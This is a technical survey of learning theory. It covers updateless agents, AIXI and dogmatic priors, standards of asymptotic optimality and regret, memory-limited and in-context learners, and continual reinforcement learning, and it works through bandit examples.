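The agent later learns for certain that he does not exist. After years of study, it also concludes that its 2% prior was careless and that 0.1% would have been sensible. At 0.1%, the expected value of paying is 0.001 × $10,000 − 0.999 × $100, or about −$90. The updateless agent still pays, because paying was the best policy under its original prior.

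An ordinary Bayesian can also start with a bad prior, and some priors prevent it from ever learning the truth, as the next section explains. But here the agent has learned from the evidence that there is no benefactor, and it would keep its money if it acted on its posterior.

Defenders can reply that this happens only where branches affect one another. If the agent is careless about the risky arm of a slot machine, its policy corrects the mistake as results come in. The objection is strongest for an agent that commits very early, before it understands much about predictors or benefactors, because that is when it knows least about which branches are connected.

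*Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (Soto, 2024) argues that every agent faces a trade-off between using what it learns and keeping the strategic benefits of ignoring it. The agent must decide how much to ignore based on the beliefs it has at the time. This weakens the hope that sufficiently intelligent agents would avoid conflict simply by being updateless. Suppose two agents each demand a share of $100, and both get nothing if their demands total more than that. If each expects the other to give way to a firm demand, both may commit to asking for $60. An agent that updates could back down on seeing the other's commitment, but two updateless agents may both stand firm and get nothing.

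An agent can limit early mistakes by becoming updateless only from now on. It adopts the policy that is best by its present beliefs, so it pays for coin tosses that are still to come at that point and refuses for any whose result it already knows. Even an agent that acts on its posterior can see the advantage of making this change. But how the agent then behaves depends heavily on when it made the change. Two agents with the same evidence and the same original prior will treat the same mugging differently if one became updateless before learning the result of the toss and the other afterwards.

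*Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) proposes a different remedy, which researchers were still discussing in 2025. When an agent thinks of a possibility it had overlooked, it revises its prior to include it and then follows the policy that is best under the new prior. Ordinary observations don't change the prior. An open-minded agent still pays when the coin lands tails, because it had considered both results from the start. If it discovers a previously overlooked reason to doubt the benefactor, it can lower the 2% and refuse.

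The proposal must clearly distinguish discovering a new possibility from learning which known possibility is true. Otherwise, an agent could treat any unwelcome result as an oversight and refuse to pay, and a predictor that foresaw this would not reward it after heads. The digit of π is hard to classify. The agent had considered both an odd and an even digit, which suggests that it should pay. But calculating the digit shows that one of these was never possible, which looks more like correcting a mistake in the prior.

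## How the optimal policy depends on the prior

The prior determines which policies are Bayes-optimal, but how well they do depends on the environment the agent actually faces. Suppose the risky arm in the three-pull problem really pays 90% of the time. The optimal learner tries it first, and this pull has a 10% chance of failing. If it fails, the learner takes the safe arm for its last two pulls, which yield 1.10 payouts on average instead of the 1.80 expected from the risky arm. The learner never discovers that the risky arm was better, because pulling the safe arm provides no evidence about the risky one.

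Even when the pulls never end, the optimal learner can permanently abandon a good arm. If γ is 0.9, it still tries the risky arm first and abandons it permanently after one failure. A more patient agent gives the arm more chances, but for any constant γ below 1, some finite run of failures will make it stop, and even an excellent arm can produce such a run.

The agent acted correctly given its prior, because after one failure there is only a 1% chance that the arm pays at least 90% of the time. Its later experience also agrees with its beliefs, since it expects 0.55 payouts per pull from the safe arm and gets them. Leike explains that if the prior includes the true environment, a Bayesian agent's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value. Its estimates for the policies it does not follow, however, can stay wrong forever.

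### AIXI

One might hope that a broad enough prior would prevent such failures. AIXI, a theoretical agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in 2000, has about the broadest prior possible. It is the Bayes-optimal agent for a prior over all computable environments, meaning those that a computer program could simulate. Simpler environments get more weight:

weight of environment E = 2^(−K(E))

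Here K(E) is the length in bits of the shortest program for E, so ten extra bits reduce the weight by a factor of about a thousand. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but theorists use it as a model of an ideal learner.

The length of a program depends on the programming language. For an agent that only makes predictions, this hardly matters, because switching languages changes the bound on its number of errors only by a constant. For some time, researchers did not know whether the choice of language matters as little for an agent that acts.

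### When a Bayes-optimal policy catches up

*Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (Hutter, 2002) proves that if some policy approaches the informed optimum in the long run in every environment that the prior allows, then the Bayes-optimal policy does too. The informed optimum is the value that an agent could achieve if it knew the true environment from the start.

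The proof is short. Let a policy's shortfall in an environment be the difference between its value there and the informed optimum. The Bayes-optimal policy has the highest average value under the prior, so its average shortfall is no larger than that of any other policy p. If the prior gives the true environment a probability of w, that environment contributes w times its shortfall to the average. No shortfall is negative, so

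shortfall of the Bayes-optimal policy in the true environment ≤ average shortfall of p ÷ w

For example, if p loses at most 5 payouts in every environment and w is 1%, the Bayes-optimal policy loses at most 500. This bound is uninformative over 100 pulls, since no policy can lose more than 100 payouts. But w does not depend on the number of steps, so if p's shortfall per step shrinks to zero in every environment as the interaction gets longer, the Bayes-optimal policy's does too.

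Hutter applies this to Markov decision processes in which some policy keeps returning to every state. Given m steps, an agent could act at random for about m^(2/3) of them, estimate how the environment works, and then follow the best policy according to its estimates. Its shortfall per step falls in proportion to m^(−1/3), so a thousand times as many steps make it ten times smaller. If the prior allows only finitely many such processes, the Bayes-optimal policy's shortfall falls at least as fast.

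This version of the theorem assumes that the agent plans for a known number of steps. Hutter proves another version for agents that discount rewards and never stop. For the same decision processes, his proof requires the agent's effective horizon to keep growing. The effective horizon is the number of steps that carry nearly all the weight of the agent's future rewards. It grows if the reward at time t has weight 1/t², but stays the same under geometric discounting.

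According to Leike, this second version has caused a lot of confusion because readers easily overlook which histories it covers. It requires the policy p to do well after the histories that the Bayes-optimal agent produces, even if that agent has explored very little. With a growing horizon, p can ignore the past and explore everything again, since this takes up a shrinking share of the time that matters. In the endless bandit problem with γ = 0.9, exploring again always loses a substantial share of the future value, so the condition fails and the agent that gave up the risky arm never catches up.

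AIXI does not catch up in every environment either. Laurent Orseau proved that no Bayes-optimal policy converges to the informed optimum in all computable environments, because of what he called the "good enough effect". In Leike's version of the proof, one action always gives a reward of 1/2, while the other leads through a long stretch without any reward. At some point the agent decides that 1/2 is good enough and stops exploring. Another computable environment is identical up to that point, but afterwards the long stretch leads to a reward of 1 at every step. The agent stops exploring there too, so it keeps getting 1/2 per step instead of 1.

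### Dogmatic priors

Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the choice of prior can make an agent behave far worse than this. For almost any computable policy, however bad, they can construct a prior, which they call dogmatic, that makes AIXI follow that policy. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the construction works as follows.

1. Start with any prior that covers all computable environments, and choose a policy π to enforce.
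2. Define a punishing environment. As long as the agent follows π, its observations have exactly the probabilities that the original prior would predict. As soon as the agent departs from π, its reward drops to 0 and stays there forever.
3. Give the punishing environment a probability of 1/(1 + ε), where ε is a small number, and divide the remaining ε/(1 + ε) among all environments in proportion to the original prior.

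While the agent follows π, the punishing environment and the original prior make identical predictions, so no observation can change their relative weights. The agent expects an average reward of at most ε/(1 + ε) from departing from π, because it would get nothing in the punishing environment. It therefore follows π as long as it expects an average reward above ε from doing so.

In the endless bandit problem, the policy might be "always pull the safe arm", which is worth 0.55 per pull. If the agent thinks there is a 46% chance that pulling the risky arm would end all payouts forever, pulling it is worth at most 0.54. The agent therefore stays with the safe arm whatever else it believes, and a million pulls of the safe arm would not change that choice.

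A dogmatic prior still gives every computable environment some probability, including the true one, so a broad prior does not guarantee that an agent will act well. A predictor with a bad prior sees its mistakes and corrects them, but an agent with a bad prior may never take the action that would reveal its mistake. The choice of programming language used to define the prior therefore matters more for an agent than for a predictor. In Leike's example, a task gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit. With a suitable dogmatic prior, AIXI gets only a third of the bits right, although random guessing would get half.

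The result also undermines a proposed measure of intelligence. Shane Legg and Hutter define an agent's intelligence as its average value over all computable environments, weighted by a prior such as AIXI's. AIXI gets the highest possible score when the measure uses the same prior as AIXI. But if AIXI is given a dogmatic prior and the measure's prior stays the same, its score can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible. With some other priors in the measure, an agent that does nothing gets nearly the highest score.

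Leike agrees that dogmatic priors are unnatural, which is a reason not to choose one, but it is hard to say exactly what makes a prior natural. One could require that the language behind the prior can easily run programs written in an ordinary language. The dogmatic language passes this test, since it needs only seven extra bits when ε is 1%. One could also require that the ordinary language can easily run programs written in the dogmatic one, but the result then depends on which language counts as ordinary.

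The theorem shows that bad priors exist but gives no reason to think they are common. Still, the agent in the bandit example could miss an excellent arm even though it began with a uniform prior, which few people would call unnatural. So Cole Wyeth's objection that updateless agents are bound by careless early priors also applies, to some extent, to ordinary Bayesian agents.

### Pareto optimality

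Pareto optimality is a weaker standard that doesn't require a prior. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every possible environment and better in at least one. Every Bayes-optimal policy meets this standard if its prior gives each environment a positive probability, because a policy that was never worse and sometimes better would have a higher average value under that prior.

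This standard can be useful when there are few possible environments. Suppose the agent has two pulls and the risky arm pays either 20% or 90% of the time. A plan that tries the risky arm, then switches after a success and stays after a failure, earns an average of 0.47 in the first case and 1.485 in the second. Staying after a success and switching after a failure earns 0.68 and 1.765. The first plan is not Pareto optimal because the second does better in both cases.

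Leike and Hutter show, however, that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, so Pareto optimality cannot be used to rule any out. Suppose a rival seems better than a policy π. The two policies act differently after some history. A computable environment exists that leads the agent to that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent does what π would do and 0 forever otherwise. The rival does worse than π in that environment, so it does not Pareto dominate π.

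### Optimality in the long run

Other standards require an agent to do well eventually in every environment of some class, whatever its prior. At each step, the agent's gap is the value an informed agent could achieve in the true environment from the current history onwards, minus the value the actual agent will achieve on average. Both values are weighted averages of future rewards.

| Standard | What must shrink to zero over time |
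|---|---|
| Strong asymptotic optimality | the gap |
| Asymptotic optimality in mean | the gap, averaged over the histories the agent might have had |
| Weak asymptotic optimality | the gap, averaged over all steps so far |
| Sublinear regret | the expected reward lost so far, divided by the number of steps |

*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) proves that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. The argument resembles Orseau's. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1/2 and another gives nothing, and let γ be 0.9. Each time the agent uses the second action, it falls at least 0.05 short of the optimal value, so a strongly optimal agent must eventually stop using it. But in another environment, which looks the same up to that point, the second action gives a reward of 1 from the third consecutive use onwards. Switching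 to it would be worth 0.81, but the agent keeps taking the first action and gets 1/2 forever.

Weak asymptotic optimality allows an agent to keep exploring as long as it explores less and less often. Lattimore and Hutter prove that under geometric discounting some policy meets this standard. The policy goes through a list of all computable environments and acts on the first one that fits its history. At step t it also has a 1/t chance of starting a burst of about log t random actions. The bursts have to get longer because some rewards appear only after a long series of unrewarding steps.

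No computer can carry out this policy. No deterministic computable policy is even weakly optimal, because there is a computable environment that gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent deviates from that policy. Lattimore and Hutter don't find this too worrying, since such an environment must be about as complex as the agent and designed to defeat it. The concern would be more serious if the environment contained another learner.

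If the agent's horizon grows in proportion to its age, weak optimality can be impossible even for uncomputable policies. At step 1,000, such an agent may need to explore for another 1,000 steps to find out whether something pays off in the long run. Each such exploration would lower its average, however old the agent was.

Leike points out that these impossibility results do not apply to policies that randomise. If an agent has a very small probability of exploring at the next step, its gap is also very small, even if it explores infinitely often.

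### Thompson sampling and optimism

Thompson sampling provides this kind of randomness. An agent that has seen the risky arm fail once still has a 20% chance of drawing a value of θ above 0.55, so it will probably try the arm again before long. In Leike's version for general environments, the agent acts on each draw for one effective horizon before drawing again.

Leike proves that this policy is asymptotically optimal in mean for any countable class of environments that includes the true one. In simple cases, this is because the agent tends to find out which environments are wrong. If it draws one that is too optimistic, it learns from getting lower rewards than expected. If an environment is too pessimistic, the agent discovers this when it follows the policy for a better one. The policy is not strongly optimal, because once the agent starts exploring, it continues for the whole horizon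 even if the first step shows that it should stop.

A policy with this guarantee can collect much less reward in the short run. In one of Leike's examples, the first arm gives a reward slightly below 1, exactly one of n other arms gives 1, and the rest give 0. Suppose n is 100 and the first arm gives 0.99. Over 100 pulls, the Bayes-optimal policy always pulls the first arm and collects 99 in total, while Thompson sampling searches for the perfect arm and collects about 50. Thompson sampling would eventually make up the difference, but not within 100 pulls.

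Other agents explore more deliberately. An optimistic agent acts as if it were in the best environment that fits the evidence, so it keeps testing a promising action until the evidence rules it out. Leike credits Peter Sunehag and Hutter with showing that optimism can also lead to asymptotic optimality. Lattimore's BayesExp follows the Bayes-optimal policy except when it expects to learn a lot from exploring. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if its horizon grows more slowly than its age.

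### Regret and irreversible traps

Regret here is how much less total reward the learning agent gets than the best policy for the true environment. If regret grows more slowly than the number of steps m, the average loss per step goes to zero.

No policy can guarantee this in every environment. Suppose an agent must open one of two doors. One leads to a reward of 1 per step forever and the other to 0 forever, and nothing shows which is which. Whichever door the agent opens, its regret after m steps is m if the other door was the good one. If it tosses a coin, its expected regret is m/2 whichever door is good.

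To rule out such cases, Leike assumes that the environment is recoverable: after any series of mistakes, the agent can switch to the best policy, and the value it has permanently lost shrinks to zero over time. In these environments, and under some conditions on discounting, asymptotic optimality in mean implies sublinear regret, so Thompson sampling has both.

The converse does not hold. An agent that takes an arm paying 0 instead of one paying 1 at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on makes only 20 mistakes in its first million steps. But under geometric discounting, the gap at each of those steps is at least 1 − γ, so it never shrinks to zero. (The next section introduces hindsight rationality, which compares a learner with modified versions of its own behaviour instead of with an informed agent.)

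The main objection to asymptotic optimality is that an agent must try everything to achieve it, including things it cannot undo. Suppose a machine pays 1/2 at every step and has a lever. The agent believes that pulling the lever has a 1% chance of raising the payment to 1 forever and a 99% chance of ending all payments. A Bayes-optimal agent never pulls it, because the expected payment would drop from 1/2 to 0.01 per step. An asymptotically optimal agent has to pull it at some point, because otherwise it would keep getting 1/2 in the environment where the lever raises the payment to 1.

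If the payments stop, no action makes any difference, so the gap is zero and the agent counts as optimal. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge this problem and say it seems unavoidable for learners in environments that allow permanent mistakes. Leike, crediting the philosopher Toby Ord, describes the choice as either getting caught in a trap or not being asymptotically optimal.

One reply is to demand asymptotic optimality only in recoverable environments. This is reasonable for a program that recommends news articles, but less so for an agent that could destroy itself or something irreplaceable. Another reply is to return to Bayes-optimality, under which the agent weighs the danger of each experiment against what it might gain. But the result depends on the prior, and to an agent with a dogmatic prior, every forbidden action looks as dangerous as pulling the lever. Only pulling the lever could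 show which agent is sensible, so the decision has to depend on the prior.

Asymptotic optimality is also an incomplete standard, because an agent could waste any finite number of steps, even the first billion, and still meet it. Leike nevertheless considers it the only nontrivial standard for general environments that doesn't depend on a prior.

### A universal agent without a model

Most theoretical agents of this kind model their environment. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) propose AIQI, an agent that instead directly predicts the total discounted reward, or return, that will follow each available action. AIQI takes the action with the highest predicted return, except that it acts at random with a small fixed probability.

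An agent does not know the return of an action until many steps later. AIQI therefore uses a separate predictor for each phase of a repeating cycle, and the cycle is long enough that each predictor learns only from complete returns. As the predictions improve, AIQI chooses better actions and so observes higher returns. Eventually its policy is close to the best one.

Kim and Lee prove that for any ε above zero, AIQI can be set up so that its gap eventually stays at or below ε. The gap need not shrink to zero, because AIQI never stops taking some random actions. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, their theorem requires that at most one action in a thousand be random.

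The proof assumes that the predictors have a "grain of truth", meaning that their hypotheses include the true probabilities of the returns. This assumption is hard to satisfy because the returns depend on AIQI's actions, which in turn depend on its predictors. Kim and Lee show that the assumption can hold if the agent has access to a reflective oracle, a theoretical device that answers questions about programs that may themselves call the oracle.

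AIQI is also limited to learning from its own behaviour. If it learns from a weak chess player's games, it estimates how good each move is when a weak player makes the later moves, so it may reject an opening that it could have played well. By Hutter's theorem, AIXI learns enough from another agent's history whenever any policy could.

Constant random exploration does not protect AIQI from traps. Suppose it has two actions at every step, one of which is fatal, and it acts at random once in a thousand steps. Even if it never chooses the fatal action deliberately, its chance of surviving 10,000 steps is less than 1%. The theorem still holds, because an agent with γ = 0.9 gives almost no weight to rewards more than 100 steps away.

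### Dropping a prior that fails a test

All the agents so far keep their original hypotheses, however surprising the evidence. Weinstein's alternative, mentioned earlier in connection with Dutch books, is to replace a model that fails a statistical test. Suppose an agent is certain that the risky arm pays half the time, and it watches someone else pull the arm ten times. Under Bayes' rule, even ten successes would leave its estimate at 1/2, so it would plan to take the safe arm whatever it saw.

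Suppose the agent replaces its model with a uniform prior if all ten pulls succeed. Its estimate would then jump to 11/12, and it would choose the risky arm. This is dynamically inconsistent, because the agent abandons the plan that was best under its original prior, even though that prior gave ten successes a nonzero probability.

Under the original prior, the expected loss from the inconsistency is only about 0.00005 for each later pull, because the chance of ten successes is 1 in 1,024 and choosing the risky arm would then lose 0.05 per pull. If the risky arm actually succeeds 90% of the time, the model has a 35% chance of failing the test, and the agent then gains 0.35 on every later pull. Requiring only five successes would raise the chance of detecting the error to 59%, but the test would also reject a correct model 1 time in 32.

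Such a test can detect errors only in the agent's predictions about what it observes. It would not help an agent that has settled on the safe arm, because that arm pays 55% of the time, as the agent predicts. A dogmatic agent would pass every such test for the same reason.

A Bayesian can often get the same benefit without inconsistency by allowing for the alternative in advance. If the agent had given the uniform model a probability of 1%, ten successes would have raised that probability to 48% and the agent's estimate to 0.70. It would then choose the risky arm, as it had planned to do in that case. But this works only for alternatives the agent has already thought of. An agent that rejects its model first and looks for a replacement afterwards could not have included the replacement in its original plan, so it has to give up either the plan or the chance to correct its mistake.

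## Learners with limited memory or limited choice of policies

A Bayes-optimal policy may call for a different action after every history, but a real learner has finite memory and can't store every history. Its design also allows only some of the rules that would fit in that memory. Such a learner might still have one best rule to follow throughout, or it might do best to keep changing its rule forever.

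### Frozen weights and a changing memory

A neural network can go on learning after its designers have stopped training it. A recurrent network carries an internal state from each step to the next. Its weights are the numbers that determine how it updates this state and chooses its output:

output = f(latest input, previous state)

new state = g(latest input, previous state)

The network's input includes the latest observation and its last action. Once the designers freeze the weights, f and g stay the same, so the network follows a single policy. Its state still changes with every observation, so it can act better on the twentieth step than on the first.

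Training pushes such a network towards the Bayes-optimal policy. The trainers draw a new problem from a fixed distribution for each episode and adjust the weights to raise the average reward over many episodes. A Bayes-optimal policy maximises expected utility under a prior that matches this distribution, and the average reward is an estimate of that expected utility.

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested whether training produces Bayes-optimal behavior. They used ten prediction tasks, such as predicting the next toss of a biased coin, and four two-armed bandit tasks. Each episode lasted 20 steps. They knew the optimal solution to every task, and for the bandits they calculated it with the Gittins index. After training, the networks' predictions and rewards were almost indistinguishable from those of the Bayes-optimal agents.

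The internal states matched less exactly. A Bayes-optimal agent that predicts coin tosses keeps only the counts of heads and tails, so heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads leave it in the same state. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that their networks sometimes stored such histories as different states, which wastes memory but does not lower the reward.

These were small tasks from 2020. The result holds only if the network can represent the optimal policy and training finds it, and these conditions often fail in larger tasks.

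### Language models that learn in context

A large language model usually has frozen weights while people use it, but it can learn from its context, the text it can read at once. It too follows a single policy, though the evidence so far suggests this policy is often not Bayes-optimal when the task requires exploration.

*When Do We Need LLMs?* (2026) summarises tests from 2025 in which language models played bandit problems and simple games. The models explored poorly because they favoured actions that had done well or that they had already taken often. They also failed to act on what they knew. Training on bandit problems does not necessarily help, since *When Greedy Wins* (2025) describes a bias towards exploitation that emerges during such training. Newer models may do better than those tested in 2025.

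One likely reason language models differ from the recurrent networks is that they learn mainly by predicting text. A model can predict text well without exploring, so the argument that training leads to Bayes-optimal actions doesn't apply.

According to *Semantic Bandits* (2026), a model's prior associations with words also bias how it balances exploration and exploitation. This can be rational, since a Bayesian who thinks labels are informative will also try a slot machine labelled "reliable" before one labelled "faulty". The behaviour is suboptimal only under a prior that treats the labels as meaningless, which the experimenter may have had in mind.

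A context also has a limited length. Behdin and colleagues accept that in-context learning can count as continuing to learn after deployment, but they regard it as an open question whether a finite context is enough to explore and to work out which past actions led to a reward.

### Randomising in place of memory

An agent with no memory may have to choose its actions at random to act optimally. Armstrong gives an example in *In partially observable environments, stochastic policies can be optimal*. Two states, 1a and 1b, look the same to the agent. It has two actions, A and B, and finds out its rewards only later.

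| | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| State 1a | lose R, stay in 1a | gain R, move to 1b |
| State 1b | gain R, move to 1a | lose R, stay in 1b |

An agent that always chooses A may gain R once, but then it is stuck in 1a and loses R on every turn. Always choosing B fails in the same way. Suppose instead that the agent chooses A with probability p on each turn. In the long run it spends a fraction p of its time in 1a, and its average reward per turn is

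p × (1 − 2p)R + (1 − p) × (2p − 1)R = −(1 − 2p)²R

This is highest at p = 1/2, where it is zero. The best memoryless rule is therefore a fair coin toss.

An agent with one bit of memory can remember its last action and alternate between A and B. It then gains R on every turn except perhaps the first, which is more than any randomized policy without memory can gain here.

With perfect recall, randomising never helps, because a randomised policy is equivalent to picking a deterministic policy at random before the start, and at least one of those policies must do as well as the average. Without memory, this equivalence no longer holds. The coin-tossing agent sometimes plays A, B, A, B, a sequence that neither of its deterministic rules can produce. The absent-minded driver does better by tossing a coin for the same reason.

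### A fixed rule that never settles

An agent with little memory can behave as if it never stops learning. *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Marklund and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that watches a sequence of 0s and 1s and gets a reward of 1 whenever it predicts the next bit correctly. At each step the bit flips with a fixed but unknown probability p.

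Suppose there is a 95% chance that p is 0.9 and a 5% chance that it is 0.1. An agent with plenty of memory soon learns which is true and is right 90% of the time from then on. An agent with only one bit of memory has to use it to store the latest observation, because it can't use p to predict the next observation without remembering the last one. Its best rule is to always predict a flip, and it can expect to be right 86% of the time. If p is 0.1, it is right only 10% of the time and never learns that p is 0.1.

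This agent replaces the contents of its memory at every step, although its environment is stationary. Kumar and colleagues describe it as pursuing a moving target. Its regret against an agent that knows p never disappears. Yet "predict the opposite of the last bit" is a fixed rule, and it is the best one for an agent with that much memory.

If the numbers of memory states, actions and observations are finite and fixed, there are only finitely many deterministic rules for updating the memory and choosing an action, so at least one of them is best under the prior. If rewards are discounted at a constant rate, there is also a best rule among those that randomise.

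However, the proof that the best plan stays best does not apply here, because it assumes the agent can change its action after one history without changing it after any other. Suppose p is 0.1 and an engineer keeps the full record of the sequence. After twenty steps with hardly any flips, the engineer will want to change the agent's rule, but the agent can't reach that conclusion because it has already discarded the evidence.

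Kumar and colleagues propose judging learners by their long-run average reward, subject to a limit on computation. By this standard, forgetting is harmless if the information will never matter again or if the agent can relearn it quickly. They compare the second case to a software engineer who has forgotten a programming language but soon picks it up again for a year-long project.

### When the best agents never stop learning

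Continual reinforcement learning is the study of problems in which an agent should never stop learning. To define these problems, Abel and colleagues divide an agent into a set of base policies and a learning rule that selects among them, much as Bowling and Elelimy do. For a neural network, each setting of the weights is a base policy, and the learning rule is the training algorithm. An agent has stopped learning if, from some point on, it acts exactly as one base policy would. A problem is continual if none of the best available agents ever stops learning.

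They illustrate this with a grid world that has ten versions, each with its own walls and rewards. At every step, the world has a 0.001 probability of changing to another version, and the agent cannot see which version it is in. They compare two agents that use Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of how good each action is in each state and moves it part of the way towards each new piece of evidence. The step size determines how far the estimate moves.

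One agent kept a constant step size of 0.1, so after 50 further updates a piece of evidence had only 0.5% of its original weight. The other agent's step size shrank to zero, so its estimates eventually stopped changing. Over 250 runs, the agent with the constant step size earned more reward on average. Abel and colleagues call this conclusion unsurprising, since a policy that suits one version of the world does badly in the others.

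An agent that knew the ten versions and the probability of a change could keep a posterior over which version it was in, and its best action would be a fixed function of that posterior. The result therefore does not show that the problem lacks a fixed optimal policy.

A smaller example shows how both descriptions can be true. Suppose one of two slot machines pays 1 and the other pays 0, and they swap with probability 0.001 before each pull. The best policy is to stay with a machine after a payout and switch after a failure, which yields an average of 0.999 per pull. If the base policies are "always pull the left machine" and "always pull the right machine", the best agent switches between them forever, so the problem is continual. If we add the stay-or-switch policy to the base policies, the best agent follows it from the start and never changes policy. The problem is then not continual,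 although the machines and the agent's behaviour are the same as before.

Abel and colleagues prove that any continual problem has another base set that generates the same agents but makes the problem non-continual, except in the special case where every available agent is either a base policy or optimal.

They deny that this makes the definition empty. They suspect that any definition of learning or convergence has to refer to some arbitrary set of this kind. In practice, designers also don't choose the set freely, because they can build only networks of a certain size and need training methods that run fast enough. This is a good defence of the definition as a tool for engineers. But whether an agent "never stops learning" then depends partly on how its designers divided it into base policies and a learning rule.

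### Whether a fixed optimum exists

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) want to move away from optimal policies altogether. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, they criticise treating learning as a search that can stop once the agent finds a solution. They prefer to think of learning as adaptation, but leave open how to evaluate an agent that cannot find an optimal solution.

Bowling and Elelimy go further and argue that a setting that needs continual learning should not have a fixed optimal policy, because learning would end once the agent found it. They also point out that a real agent can never return to an earlier situation. A person who has read a sentence, for example, can't go back to not having read it. An agent therefore can't estimate a policy's expected reward by restarting the world and trying again.

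The opposing view is that an optimal policy still exists, but not among the state policies under consideration. Leike's theorem covers every environment in this setting, so each has an optimal policy that uses the full history.

This settles whether an optimal policy exists, but the policy may still not be useful. The best function of the full history may be impossible to store or compute, and an agent with only one lifetime may never get the evidence needed to find it. Bowling and Elelimy are therefore right that it is a poor target for a real learner. The best rule that fits within the agent's memory is a more realistic target, but even that can be infeasible to find, as it was for the forgetful agents that Tewolde and colleagues studied.

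Rojas and Lee (2025), in *Ergodic Risk Measures*, see a conflict between continual learning and dynamic consistency. They consider agents that care about risk as well as average reward, and require them to work with finite memory and keep responding to new observations. They argue that an agent with dynamically consistent judgements of risk cannot do this, because no later observation could change its view of which option is riskier.

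This argument seems mistaken. Dynamic consistency requires only that if an agent will prefer one option to another whatever it observes, it already prefers that option now. The agent can still prefer the risky slot machine after a success and the safe one after a failure. An agent that maximises expected reward is consistent in this sense and still responds to what it observes. Finite memory is a more serious difficulty, because the agent may forget what it needs to carry out its plan.

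### Hindsight rationality

As an alternative standard, Bowling and Elelimy propose hindsight rationality, an idea from game theory. It compares an agent with modified versions of itself, in the situations that the agent actually encountered. A deviation is a systematic change to the state policies that the agent's learning rule selects, such as "always use this one instead". The regret for a deviation is

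(1/T) × Σ [ (expected return after hₜ with the deviation) − (expected return after hₜ without it) ]

The sum runs over the first T steps, and hₜ is the agent's history at step t. The return is the total discounted reward from that step up to some horizon. An agent is hindsight rational with respect to a set of deviations if, in any environment, its regret for each deviation shrinks to zero over time.

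The standard does not require the environment to be stationary or mistakes to be reversible. How demanding it is depends on the set of deviations. Suppose we look only one pull ahead in the example of the two machines that occasionally swap. "Always left" and "always right" would each earn 0.5 per pull in the long run. If these are the only deviations, an agent that earns 0.5 has no regret, although it could earn 0.999. If the agent's state includes its last action and result, we can add the deviation "stay after a payout, switch after a failure", which increases the regret to about 0.5 per pull. Choosing the deviations thus raises much the same problem as choosing the base policies.

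Bowling and Elelimy answer three objections:

- **Nobody can observe what a deviation would have earned.** They reply that the agent can estimate this if it randomises enough. If it takes an action only 10% of the time and the deviation would always take it, each result of that action counts ten times.
- **A deviation would have led the agent into different situations.** They accept this but consider only how much the agent would have gained by deviating in the situations it was actually in.
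- **The standard cannot rank agents.** They concede this, because two agents encounter different situations and their regrets are not comparable. Benchmarks may still have to use expected discounted reward.

Their second answer, hindsight rationality, does not penalise an agent for walking into a trap, and neither does asymptotic optimality. Once an agent has pulled a lever that ends all its payments forever, no deviation would bring them back, so its average regret shrinks to zero.

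### A world bigger than the learner

Many arguments for continual learning assume the big world hypothesis, the idea that the world is far more complex than any agent in it. A small agent cannot represent the best policy for such a world, so it should keep adjusting an approximate policy to its current situation.

Kumar and colleagues illustrate the difference in scale with an estimate that a complete description of the universe would take at most 10¹²⁰ bits. For an agent that knew all of this, no environment would be nonstationary. They also cite a bound for an ideal predictor with unlimited memory. Its average regret is at most the amount of information to be learned divided by the number of steps. With 10¹²⁰ bits to learn, the bound guarantees nothing useful within any realistic time. An agent can therefore have good reason to treat the world as changing, even if the world's deepest laws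 are fixed.

*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) derives the agent's limits by treating the environment as one large computation and the agent as a small part of it, like a pattern of cells in Conway's Game of Life. The agent occupies finitely many cells, so there are always some sequences of observations and actions that it cannot produce.

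They then propose a goal for such an agent, which they call interactivity:

interactivity = K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour given past behaviour)

Here K is the length of the shortest program that produces the behaviour. Interactivity is high when the agent's future behaviour is complex but predictable from its past. Nobody can compute K in general, so the paper uses a practical version of interactivity that measures how much the agent's predictions improve because it keeps learning. The paper proves that an agent whose goal is high interactivity is suboptimal if it ever stops learning.

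That conclusion follows almost directly from the goal, because an agent that has stopped learning scores zero. It does not show that an agent pursuing ordinary rewards must keep learning forever. The size of the world matters only to the extent that it affects the reward. The checkers program that Behdin and colleagues accept as a finished learner is also a tiny part of a huge world, but nothing outside the board affects its reward.

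Experiments by Lewandowski and colleagues show that learning forever can be difficult for a network even when it is the only goal. Their agents observed only their own actions, so nothing outside them could change. Standard deep networks still failed to sustain their interactivity, while simpler, purely linear networks sustained it and did better as they grew.

### Keeping deployed systems learning

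Behdin and colleagues apply these ideas to deployed agents, which they argue should keep learning if they cannot reach an optimal policy but still receive a reliable reward signal. They give four reasons why a deployed agent's situation will keep changing: its actions affect the environment, the environment also changes by itself, people revise the agent's goals, and events occur that were absent from its training.

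One of their examples is the ride-hailing company Lyft, which in 2021 began using reinforcement learning to match drivers with passengers and to update its estimates from live results. Each match moves a driver, which changes the matches that are possible next. Lyft reported millions of additional rides and more than $30 million in extra revenue a year. After the code-completion tool Cursor Tab began learning from frequent live feedback, it made 21% fewer suggestions and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. These figures are good evidence that fresh feedback is valuable, but they don't show that a system has to change its weights to use it, since a frozen network with enough memory might also have adapted.

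One objection is that companies already retrain their systems regularly. Behdin and colleagues agree that this can count as continual learning if the system itself decides when to retrain. But engineers usually step in after performance has dropped. In the bit-flipping example, this would be like engineers with the full record changing the rule of an agent that could not have noticed the problem itself.

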